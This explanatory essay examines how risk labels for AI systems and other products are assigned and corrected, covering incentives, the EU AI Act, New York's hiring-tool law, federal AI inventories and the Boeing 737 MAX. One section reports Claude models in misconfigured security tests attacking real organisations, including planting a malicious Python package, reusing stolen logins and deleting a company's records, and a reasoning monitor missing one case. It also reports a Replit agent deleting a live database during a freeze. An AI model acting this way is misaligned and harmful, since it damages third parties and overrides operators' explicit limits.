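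The round-robin test and the fuel depots are the strongest evidence against the claim that a calculation makes labels objective. Assessors given the same method and description rarely agreed, and the committee that drew the table influenced the labels as much as they did. The written record did at least let the reviewers correct the valve figure, whereas nobody can check why one of the five ethics experts thought the scan tool was prohibited. That record would be more useful if companies varied each doubtful figure in turn and reported whether the label changed, which only one depot had begun to do.

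Software that labels actions at run time will treat similar requests more consistently than 19 engineers would, but somebody has to supply the examples that define a correct label. Suppose two of the retailer's employees separately label 200 of the agent's past actions and disagree on 40. A classifier that matches the first employee on 95% of the actions can match the second on at most 85%. The vendor could truthfully advertise 95%, but the retailer would still need to decide which employee was right about each of the 40 actions.

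## Which way incentives push the label

The engineers in the round-robin test gained nothing from a low label or a high one. Outside research studies, most people who assign labels gain or lose something by the choice, and that stake can decide a doubtful case without anyone lying. If the retailer's staff can't tell whether the refund tool is medium or high risk, the label may depend on whether the person choosing it also has to find clerks to do the reviews.

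### What each assigner stands to gain

| Assigner | Reason to label low | Reason to label high |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Lower costs and an earlier sale | Less liability if something goes wrong |
| Consultant | A pleased client who may come back | Less blame after an accident |
| Regulator | Less blame for delay | Less blame for harm |
| Employee using an agent | The job gets finished | An excuse if it goes badly |

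A high label costs the maker money before the first sale, while any liability from a low label comes later, if at all. Commercial pressure can affect even companies with experienced safety engineers, as it did Boeing during the 737 MAX programme.

A consultant's two motives can lead to the same answer if the client already expects a strict one, as may have happened with the British fuel depots. Some consultants also sell the work that a high label creates. New York City requires independent bias audits of some hiring software. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, three firms produced more than half of the published audits. Those firms gain customers whenever an employer decides the law covers its software.

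People blame regulators for accidents and for products that arrive late. They are usually louder about accidents, because an injured patient can appear on the news, while a patient who would have benefited from a delayed device rarely knows it. This should make regulators strict, unless their political superiors care more about speed.

The employee may have the strongest reason to label a task less critical than it is. A programmer who approves an agent's risky command can finish the job, while the employer bears most of the loss if the command deletes something. The programmer would have good reason to refuse if they would be blamed for the loss and someone else would benefit from the work.

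### What a high-risk label costs

Renda and colleagues made an early estimate of the cost of the EU AI Act in a study that supported the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment. The appliedAI Institute for Europe quotes their estimate as €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year for a company with 50 employees to set up and maintain compliance for one high-risk product.

The institute cites two other papers from 2021, by Laurer and colleagues and by Mueller, on the difficulty of estimating the cost, and adds that the cost depends a lot on how the product has to be assessed. The estimate also predates the final law, which promises small companies simpler documentation and lower fees. The estimate is for a first product, and a second could presumably reuse much of the paperwork and staff training.

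Even so, the sum is large for a young company. The German AI startups in the institute's study had raised a median of €1.42 million to €2.42 million, depending on risk category. The first year of compliance would therefore take between 9% and 22% of what a typical startup had raised, although many startups have fewer than 50 employees and might pay less. Investors didn't seem to be avoiding the high-risk companies, which had raised €7.16 million on average, compared with €5.66 million for the low-risk ones. But those figures date from July 2024, just before the Act entered into force.

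The cost could affect how a company labels its product. Suppose a company can save €216,000 by treating its product as exempt, and the authorities catch one wrong exemption in twenty. If the company knows the exemption is wrong, it still saves money on average by claiming it, unless getting caught would cost more than about €4.3 million. If the company honestly believes there is an even chance that the exemption is right, that threshold doubles to about €8.6 million, because half the time there would be no violation to catch.

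Doubt therefore makes the low label more attractive, even to a company that would never knowingly break the law. (The calculation leaves out the company's conscience and its reputation, which may well matter more than the fine.)

### Employers who judge their own hiring tools

Nobody can check this against the EU AI Act until its high-risk duties apply, but New York City's Local Law 144 has been in force since July 2023. It requires employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to have it independently audited every year for race and gender bias, publish the audit and notify applicants.

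The employer decides whether the city's law on AI hiring tools covers its software. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes the covered tools as processes that screen applicants with technology rather than humans. An employer whose recruiters glance at each score before rejecting anyone could argue that humans do the screening.

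For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). The paper doesn't conclude that the rest broke the law. An outsider can't tell whether one of these employers doesn't use such tools, has decided in good faith that the law doesn't cover the ones it uses, or is ignoring the law. The students may also have missed a few reports, since the researchers found them hard to locate on company websites, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*.

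In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews and the handling of complaints. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same companies.

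RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) lists penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. An employer that broke the law for 100 days could owe $150,000. If the city spots only one violation in 17, the expected penalty for an employer it examines falls to about $9,000, and most employers could expect to pay much less.

Employers were also safer disclosing nothing than making a poor attempt to comply. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble finding violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. An employer that decides the law doesn't apply and publishes nothing gives an inspector less to criticise than one that publishes a flawed audit.

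These findings suggest that the incentives in New York push labels down, but nobody has measured how far. "Potential" non-compliance isn't proven, and the 17 instances may include faulty notices as well as tools that employers wrongly left out. Nor did the auditors have any reason to look for employers that had paid for an audit they didn't need. The city has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, so the risk of getting caught may rise. (DCI sells bias audits, so it benefits if employers believe that.)

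The city government also relies on self-reporting by its agencies to learn which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

### Federal agencies that label their own AI

US federal agencies have deadlines and budgets to meet, even though they don't sell their AI. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told them to classify an AI use as "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A high-impact use needs safeguards such as testing before deployment, an impact assessment and a way for people to appeal.

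OMB presumes that some uses, including pre-employment screening, are high-impact. An agency can overturn the presumption if an official sends written reasons to the agency's chief AI officer, who is responsible for both overseeing the labelling and promoting AI within the agency. OMB encourages agencies to let the officials accountable for a project's results decide which of its risks to accept. Those officials know the work best, but a high-impact label would delay their own projects.

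AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* compiles the agencies' reports for 2025. The shares in this table follow from its counts.

| Agency | AI uses | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |
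| All 41 agencies | 3,611 | 445 | 12% |

Some of these differences surely reflect what the agencies use AI for. Veterans Affairs uses it to help review colonoscopies and breast exams, while most of NASA's uses are in research. NASA told the news site FedScoop that it had first identified three uses as potentially high-impact, then found that they didn't meet the criteria (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). FedScoop also found from agencies' compliance plans that some follow much more elaborate procedures than others.

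The health department's figure is harder to explain, because OMB presumes that uses with a significant effect on human health and safety are high-impact. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* reports that the department overturned this kind of presumption for 13 uses. The department has only two high-impact uses, so it overturned 13 of at most 15 presumptions. Agencies as a whole overturned 110 and have 445 high-impact uses. If all 445 began with a presumption, agencies overturned about one in five, and the share would be higher if some did not.

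One of the health department's 13 resembles the CV tool with two descriptions. In 2024 the department listed a system for "triaging" reports about the safety of children released from its care. The system would extract information from the reports and recommend which ones staff should deal with first, and the department labeled it as affecting safety or rights. The 2025 inventory has a very similar entry, but it describes "structuring" the reports and doesn't mention priorities. The department decided this one wasn't high-impact because it only extracts data and checks that the forms are complete. The department may have removed the recommendations, which would justify the lower label, or it may have only changed the description. It didn't answer FedScoop's questions.

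Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that had the older rights or safety labels, 175 became high-impact and 32 lost their special status. Only eight other uses gained such status. For more than half of the 32, agencies said the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision.

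### What happened at the deadline

Until April 2026, a high-impact label had few consequences for an agency. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards. From 3 April, agencies had to have the safeguards in place or stop using the system.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that around that date, the Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from both of its deployed high-impact uses, and the Environmental Protection Agency removed it from a records system. Veterans Affairs kept its labels but retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment, which also exempted them from the requirements.

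The timing suggests that the deadline caused the changes, but it doesn't show that the new labels are wrong. Energy's two uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant, at one national laboratory, so the original label may well have been too high. The department may have had no reason to correct it until keeping it became burdensome. Veterans Affairs arguably did what OMB wanted if it stopped using tools that weren't ready.

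The Department of Homeland Security missed the deadline and updated its inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes a tool for checking travellers' identities that lost its high-impact label. Customs and Border Protection, the agency that runs it, gave no reason and deleted its earlier description of the safeguards. This is poor record-keeping, but avoiding work seems an unlikely motive, because the agency had apparently done much of it already.

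Another part of the department moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot" status, although it had been in operation since September 2025. OMB exempts limited pilots from the minimum safeguards, so an agency can avoid them without changing a tool's criticality label. One tool, a screening assistant at the Transportation Security Administration, did move to a higher label.

Instead of relabelling a use, an agency can keep the high label and have its chief AI officer waive any safeguard that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must base the waiver on a written risk assessment, report it to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. To overturn a presumption, an official only has to send written reasons to the chief AI officer, who passes them to OMB on request. The agency is supposed to publish a summary in both cases.

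A low label is therefore less trouble than a waiver, and agencies have hardly used waivers. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report waivers, but FedScoop found almost none in the April inventories. The Department of Energy had one, for a document search tool at Los Alamos, but it had labeled the tool not high-impact, so the tool shouldn't have needed a waiver.

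### Pressure towards a higher label

The clearest account of pressure to label tasks as more critical comes from officials who wanted to remove that pressure. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, issued a memorandum in August 2026 encouraging agencies to use more AI in hiring. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, says agencies were "overly cautious" and often treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

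Starr attributes this to incentives. An HR employee who tries something new risks accusations of misusing AI, while the benefits of faster hiring go to other parts of the agency. If the rules are unclear, many employees do nothing. The programmer is in the opposite position, which suggests that an employee's incentives depend on who gets the time the AI saves.

The testimony is useful, but Starr doesn't say how many agencies were too cautious or give examples of uses they labeled too high. OPM also has its own reasons to prefer a low label. Federal hiring takes an average of 87 days against a target of 80, and OPM is adding AI features to the hiring software it provides to other agencies.

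*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, a memorandum by OPM director Scott Kupor (2026), lists four uses that are generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements, supporting the evaluation of applicants (including screening résumés), checking files before an offer, and analysing hiring data. They count as not high-impact if an official independently reviews the underlying record and bases the decision on it. If officials merely ratify what the AI produces, Kupor wants the agency to treat the use as high-impact. These are OPM's views, and each agency still makes its own determination.

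The EU is stricter about tools that rank applicants, which stay high-risk even if recruiters can overrule them. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, generally welcomed the memorandum's clear instructions. But he objected that an AI tool can summarise and recommend candidates, greatly affecting who gets the job, and still avoid the safeguards.

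Kupor's condition is also hard to reconcile with the purpose of the tool. If an official reads 300 applications closely enough to reach an independent conclusion about each, the AI hasn't saved much time. If the official reads only the summaries, the agency saves time but should apply the high label. An agency under pressure to hire faster therefore has a reason to claim that officials read the applications closely when they didn't. Kupor anticipates this by requiring a record of the official's own reasoning, but a busy official could ask an AI to write that record.

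In other settings, some pressure pushes labels upward. Columbia News Service found that New York's law had led some employers to give up AI hiring tools, even though the city had not yet enforced it. In the round-robin test, assessors rated too high more often than too low, with nothing at stake. A maker can also use a higher class as a selling point, as Tandem did with its AI scribe. There is much less evidence on how often buyers insist on a high grade, or how often consultants recommend one mainly to protect themselves.

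### Shading or honest doubt

In the federal inventories, agencies lowered four times as many labels as they raised. Mistakes made only from uncertainty should fall in both directions, so the imbalance could reflect agencies' incentives, a narrower definition, or both. According to Brookings, the 2024 rules covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the 2025 rules cover only AI that is the principal basis for one. Under that change, even an agency with no stake in the label would have lowered more labels than it raised.

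Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that the new phrase could be confusing some officials and giving others a loophole. She argued that it is hard to tell whether AI advice was the principal basis for a person's decision, and much easier to tell whether it was part of the process. New York's state agencies had even less guidance. Werner (2025), in *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*, reports that they were largely left to regulate their own AI without clear internal policies. An official there could choose a low label without considering incentives.

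The published explanations are too short to show whether officials shaded labels deliberately. Anex-Ries complained that the health department's justifications were only two sentences long, so outsiders couldn't tell a faithful reading of the definition from an opportunistic one. To prove deliberate shading, an investigator would need something like an email in which an official admits that the label is wrong, and the New York and federal evidence includes no such email. The evidence does show that low labels are common where they save work and mistakes are hard to detect, and that some labels changed when a deadline made them burdensome.

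A company can test whether people's stakes affect their ratings without knowing their motives. The retailer could ask its refunds manager and its security reviewer to rate the agent's tools separately. Suppose they disagree on ten tools and the manager gives the lower rating on nine of them. If each were equally likely to give the lower rating, the manager would do so on nine or more of the ten tools only about 1% of the time. The manager might still sincerely believe every rating, and the security reviewer, who would be blamed for a lost database, might be rating too high. The retailer would still have to examine those ten tools, preferably with someone who has no refund target and wouldn't be blamed for a lost database.

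## What follows when a label is too low or too high

If the retailer's refunds manager rates a tool too low, the tool gets fewer tests and reviews. Any harm comes later, when something goes wrong that the missing safeguards would have caught. Outsiders can rarely trace such a failure back to the rating, but they could for the Boeing 737 MAX because two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

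### How Boeing rated MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicates that the aircraft is meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

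Aircraft makers rate the effect of each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. In late 2012 Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it shouldn't. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the first crash, states that Boeing rated this failure "major" in normal flight. A major failure may reduce the pilots' control or increase their workload.

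The rating depended on what pilots would do. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a set of recommendations from US accident investigators, lists four assumptions that Boeing based on guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA):

- Pilots would easily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal controls.
- They wouldn't need exceptional skill or strength.
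- They would immediately relieve the force on the control column, for example by moving the stabiliser back.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

The guidance gave pilots about four seconds, one to notice the problem and three to react. An international panel of aviation authorities later found no studies to support those times, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

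Boeing tested its rating in a flight simulator by moving the stabiliser the way MCAS would, but it didn't simulate the false sensor reading behind the movement. A sensor that wrongly reports a steep angle also sets off airspeed and altitude warnings and the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The pilots in both crashes therefore faced several problems at once, while the simulator pilots faced only the stabiliser movement.

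### The safeguards a higher rating would have required

Because the rating was only "major", Boeing didn't have to do two kinds of analysis. One starts with each part that could fail and works out the effects. The other starts with the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. KNKT believes the first would have revealed the weak point in MCAS, which used only one of the 737 MAX's two angle sensors on any flight.

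The rating also determines how rare a failure must be. A major failure may occur at most once in 100,000 hours, and a hazardous one at most once in 10 million. KNKT estimates that the sensors on the 737 MAX failed about once in a million hours, which is rare enough for a "major" rating but ten times too often for a "hazardous" one.

That estimate comes from a single failure in a young fleet. Boeing's figures for all 737s show 25 stick shaker activations, mostly caused by faulty sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours. That is about one in 10 million, so a single sensor might just have passed even as "hazardous". A "catastrophic" rating would have been harder to satisfy. FAA guidance quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure states that no single failed part should cause a catastrophe. (The guidance is for smaller aircraft, but the committee treats it as the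 FAA's general position.)

Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a US Air Force refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots stop it by pulling back on the stick.

### More power under the same label

In March 2016, after test pilots found that the 737 MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees per activation, instead of 0.6. The stabiliser can move only 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two activations would reach the limit if the pilots did nothing.

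Boeing reviewed the rating and kept it at "major". KNKT gives two conflicting accounts of that review. In one, pilots tried the full 2.5-degree movement in the simulator and rated it only "minor", and the "major" rating still came from high-speed flight, where the limit had barely changed. In the other, the simulator tests never included the full movement.

Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activations. They decided that several were no worse than one because pilots would undo each movement before the next. But if MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot moves it back only 1.5, one degree remains after the first activation and two after the second, and the third takes the stabiliser to its limit.

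MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last minutes of the Lion Air flight that crashed in Indonesia. The captain reacted to the first activation in under two seconds by pulling back on the column, but MCAS kept moving the stabiliser for ten seconds. He then countered the movements until he handed over to the first officer, who didn't move the stabiliser back far enough. The force needed on the column passed 100 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75.

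In the second crash, the Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently did switch off the stabiliser's motor, as the procedure requires. But the aircraft was still pushing nose-down, and flight recorder data suggest that the motor was on again about half a minute before impact.

A different crew had survived the same fault in the Lion Air aircraft the evening before its crash. They took 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 activations, to work out that they should switch off the motor. The captain's report left out the stick shaker and the switches, so the airline's duty manager treated the event as an everyday fault. Under Indonesian rules it was a serious incident that required an investigation, but the aircraft took off again the next morning.

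### Who reviewed the rating

The FAA lets some Boeing employees approve parts of an aircraft on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to the company. *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019) reports the Indonesian finding that the FAA had delegated the MCAS safety assessment "entirely". But according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA at first kept the right to approve both safety analyses that covered MCAS. It handed one to Boeing in December 2016 and the other in January 2017, two months before it certified the aircraft.

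FAA specialists may not have known what they were delegating. Boeing had told some FAA staff that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and FAA personnel saw it do so in flight tests. But Boeing hadn't updated the stabiliser's safety assessment to include the larger movement.

The committee also found that Boeing had evidence for a higher rating from the start. In a simulator session in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked colleagues whether they should raise the rating, since not every pilot would react quickly enough. Boeing recorded the test in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018, and the committee found no sign that anyone told the FAA about it.

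The test is limited evidence because the pilot was flying a wind-up turn, a steadily tightening turn used in flight tests, and Boeing already rated the failure "hazardous" in those turns. Boeing hadn't run the same test for normal flight, where the "major" rating applied. Still, the result shows that a few seconds' difference in reaction time could move the failure up a category.

### How much the rating caused

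KNKT draws the most direct link, concluding that the "major" rating "resulted in a system design that was inadequate for this failure". But many of the 89 findings in its report concern other problems. A repair shop had probably miscalibrated the sensor, the manuals didn't mention MCAS, the alert for disagreement between the two sensors wasn't working, and the crew coordinated poorly.

The NTSB puts more weight on the assumptions behind the rating and on the FAA guidance that allowed them. Its seven recommendations include developing better ways to test how pilots respond to failures. The NTSB said in a statement that the recommendations don't include an analysis of what the pilots in the two crashes did.

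The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that there was no single cause. Its report, written by the Democratic majority's staff, also blames Boeing's management, pressure to keep production on schedule, and the FAA's overly close relationship with Boeing. If that is right, Boeing might have found a way around a stricter rating too.

The rating was probably an important factor in the crashes because it let Boeing keep software that relied on a single sensor. The readings from the plane's two sensors differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 on the Ethiopian one, so software that compared them could have detected the fault. But a new rating based on the same assumptions about pilots would have been "major" again.

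### When the environment has the wrong label

For AI agents, people often label the environment as well as the task, and either label can be wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional target's computer. According to its instructions, it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the internet. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't perfectly aligned* attributes the connection to a misunderstanding.

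The wrong label already mattered when the test was set up. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's public models have. Their instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits. Both choices were reasonable for a sealed simulation but dangerous on the real internet.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company whose name was similar to the fictional target's, downloaded its users' data in bulk, and deleted records.

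In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were also reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

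The wrong label therefore explains how the models could reach real systems, but only partly explains why they attacked them. Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the tests had been sealed off as intended. Most of the evidence so far comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, though the company has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate.

A wrong label can also cause a later check to fail. When Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents, one that reads a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on that reasoning and treated the environment as simulated. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth.

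### When the label is right and the agent ignores it

Correcting the label would not have prevented every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions even though the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database. He had declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission, so the label was correct, but nothing in the software enforced it.

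| Incident | How people or the agent treated the system | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prisma, July 2026 | As a disposable copy | The database was live |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | As a test environment | The agent's access reached live data |
| Opus 4.7's security test | As part of an exercise | The company had nothing to do with it |
| Replit, July 2025 | As live and frozen | The agent changed it anyway |

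A company can prevent the first kind of mistake by checking what the agent is connected to. In the Replit case, the owner already knew this, so he needed a permission system that the agent couldn't override. Replit responded by separating its customers' development databases from their live ones. That helps with both problems, because an agent can't damage live data it can't reach, regardless of its assumptions or instructions.

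### How a false alarm hides a real one

The 737 MAX pilots also faced too many warnings. The stick shaker warned of a stall that wasn't happening, and on the Lion Air flight it didn't stop. KNKT thinks the noise may have kept the crew from hearing the stabiliser's trim wheel turn, one of the signs Boeing expected pilots to notice. The NTSB cited research finding that several competing alerts can overload pilots and delay the right response, and it recommended systems that show the crew which action matters most.

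A label that is too high has the same effect more slowly, and hospitals have measured it for years. Prescribing software warns a doctor when a drug may trigger an allergy or interact with another drug. Each warning in effect puts a high label on one prescription, because the doctor has to stop and decide whether to go ahead.

Doctors usually override drug safety alerts. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that they overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Felisberto and colleagues (2024) combined studies of drug interaction warnings and found an average override rate of about 90%.

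An override can be appropriate, for example when a doctor already knows about the interaction and is monitoring the patient for it. In a study of outpatient alerts, doctors overrode about 53%, and Nanji and colleagues (2014) judged roughly half of those overrides appropriate. In intensive care, Wong and colleagues (2018) judged about 82% of overrides appropriate, but the inappropriate ones were about six times as likely to be linked to actual or potential harm from a drug. Most of the warnings were unnecessary, but doctors also dismissed some important ones.

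Repetition seems to be a large part of the problem. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians and found that they became less likely to accept reminders as they received more of them, especially repeats for the same patient. The researchers found no sign that clinicians gradually stopped responding to a new alert, or that a heavy workload alone made them respond less. A hospital might therefore do more by removing repeats than by telling clinicians to pay attention.

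Separate levels of warning may also help. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that used the same information about drug interactions. One sorted its warnings by severity, and the other displayed them all the same way. Doctors accepted all of the most severe warnings at the first hospital and only 34% at the second. The comparison is partly unfair, because the first hospital's software didn't let doctors continue past the most severe warnings. But a hospital can only block prescriptions like that if it keeps the top level for a few real dangers, because doctors couldn't do their work if it blocked every prescription with a possible interaction.

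### What one more approval costs

People who approve an agent's actions face a similar stream of requests. Claude Code users approve nearly all of these requests, and paid testers became much less likely to refuse a dangerous command as a session went on.

Suppose the retailer's clerk checks ten risky database edits a day. If one edit in fifty is again a mistake that would cost $25,000, the retailer would lose an average of $5,000 a day without the clerk. If the clerk catches nine mistakes in ten, the average loss falls to $500 a day.

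The retailer then decides that the clerk should also approve 200 postcode corrections a day. One in fifty of those is wrong too, but each mistake costs only $5, so catching them all would save only $20 a day. Each percentage point drop in the share of bad database edits the clerk catches costs $50 a day, so a drop of even half a point would outweigh that saving. If the clerk now catches 70% of the bad edits instead of 90%, the retailer loses another $1,000 a day.

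These figures are invented. A retailer could avoid the problem by having a second clerk handle the postcodes, but without one, the high label on postcodes leaves the database less protected.

### Tools that people do without

A high label can also keep a useful tool away from people who need it. Until October 2022, US adults with mild or moderate hearing loss generally couldn't buy a hearing aid without going through a licensed seller, even though Congress had told the FDA in 2017 to create a category that people could buy directly. The FDA estimated that nearly 30 million American adults could benefit from hearing aids. High prices and embarrassment also put people off, so the rule only partly explains why some of them went without.

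The harm in such cases is hard to see because nobody investigates a hearing aid that a person never bought. The same is true of the AI hiring tools that New York employers gave up. Some may have been biased and others may have been fairer than the recruiters who replaced them, but an employer that has stopped using a tool has nothing to audit.

When a high label is expensive, it can lead people to label other systems too low. One of Boeing's main goals for the 737 MAX was to let pilots of the previous model fly it without simulator training. In 2013, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an older system, and a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed.

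## Whether a wrong label is found and corrected in time

If the retailer rates a tool too low and someone corrects the rating before the tool fails, the mistake does almost no harm. A legislature can therefore justify letting companies label their own products, even though some labels will be wrong, if it expects an inspector, a complaint or a minor incident to expose the errors. The Swedish AI scribe's class was corrected a little over eight months after its maker advertised the wrong one. To know whether that speed is typical, we need to know who checks low labels, what power they have, and how long they take.

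### How an authority can reopen a label

The European Commission's *Article 80* sets out the AI Act's procedure for providers that wrongly claim one of the four exceptions for a listed use. Only a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products already on sale, can start the procedure, and it needs "sufficient reason" to think the system is high-risk. It then evaluates the system against the exceptions and the Commission's guidelines.

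If the authority concludes that the system is high-risk, it must order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements, and it can set a deadline. The provider must correct every affected system it has made available in the EU. If the provider misses the deadline, the authority can restrict the system or take it off the national market.

Article 85, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the authority, which must take the complaint into account. But rejected job applicants can complain only if they know that software ranked them. Employers have to tell applicants that a system helps make hiring decisions only if it is high-risk, and the Act's right to an explanation has the same limit. When a system's risk label is too low, applicants therefore don't get the notice that might have prompted them to challenge the label.

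Article 80 also applies only to providers that claimed an exception, which they have to register. A company that decides its product isn't on the list at all doesn't register anything, so an authority would have to find that product some other way and use its general powers.

### What a wrong label costs the provider

Under Article 80, a provider is subject to fines if it doesn't fix the problem by the deadline or if it chose the wrong label to avoid the high-risk requirements. A provider that made an honest mistake and corrects it in time pays no fine under this procedure.

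That seems fair to a company that can't tell whether its search box counts as a ranking tool. It also gives companies a reason to cooperate. But a company with doubts can choose the low label, wait to see if anyone objects, and comply only then. To fine it for the original choice, the authority would have to prove why the company chose that label, and companies rarely write down their reasons.

The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*, an annotated copy of the penalty rules, gives the maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies, and in 2026 lawmakers extended this rule to slightly larger companies. When setting a fine, authorities consider whether the company acted deliberately or negligently, what it gained, and whether it reported the breach itself.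 They can separately fine a company up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving an authority misleading information.

Under the lower limit, a startup with a turnover of €2 million would face a maximum fine of €60,000, while Renda and colleagues estimate that the first year of compliance for one high-risk product costs €216,000 or more. The maximum fine reaches that sum only at a turnover of €7.2 million. A company with a turnover of €50 million, near the top of the EU's usual range for medium-sized companies, would risk at most €1.5 million, but deterring a company with a one in twenty chance of getting caught would take about €4.3 million. Larger companies, at least on paper, risk fines large enough to deter them. A small company may fear an order to stop selling its only product more than it fears the fine.

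### Whether the authorities are ready

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. By March 2026 the Commission's list had national contact points for only eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, counted again on 17 June 2026:

| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
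| Both required authorities designated | 9 |
| One authority designated, or a proposal or announcement | 12 |
| No authority designated | 6 |

Germany was in the middle group, but its law took effect on 29 July. Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring* reports that the agency now checks AI products and handles complaints. Denmark's position is less clear. The Future of Life Institute counts it among the nine because of a law that took effect in August 2025, but a year later B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not designated a national supervisor and had no route for complaints. The law may cover only some of the work.

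A designated authority may still lack staff who can assess a hiring tool. Some countries are also dividing the work among many existing bodies. Ireland has 15 market surveillance authorities, and the Netherlands has proposed ten. Each will know its own sector, but they could easily interpret the same exception differently.

The Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, will supervise many systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model. If a national authority suspects that one of these systems has the wrong label, it can ask the AI Office to act. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. If the AI Office finds a breach, it must publish the decision and name the company. The published decision should help other providers check their own labels.

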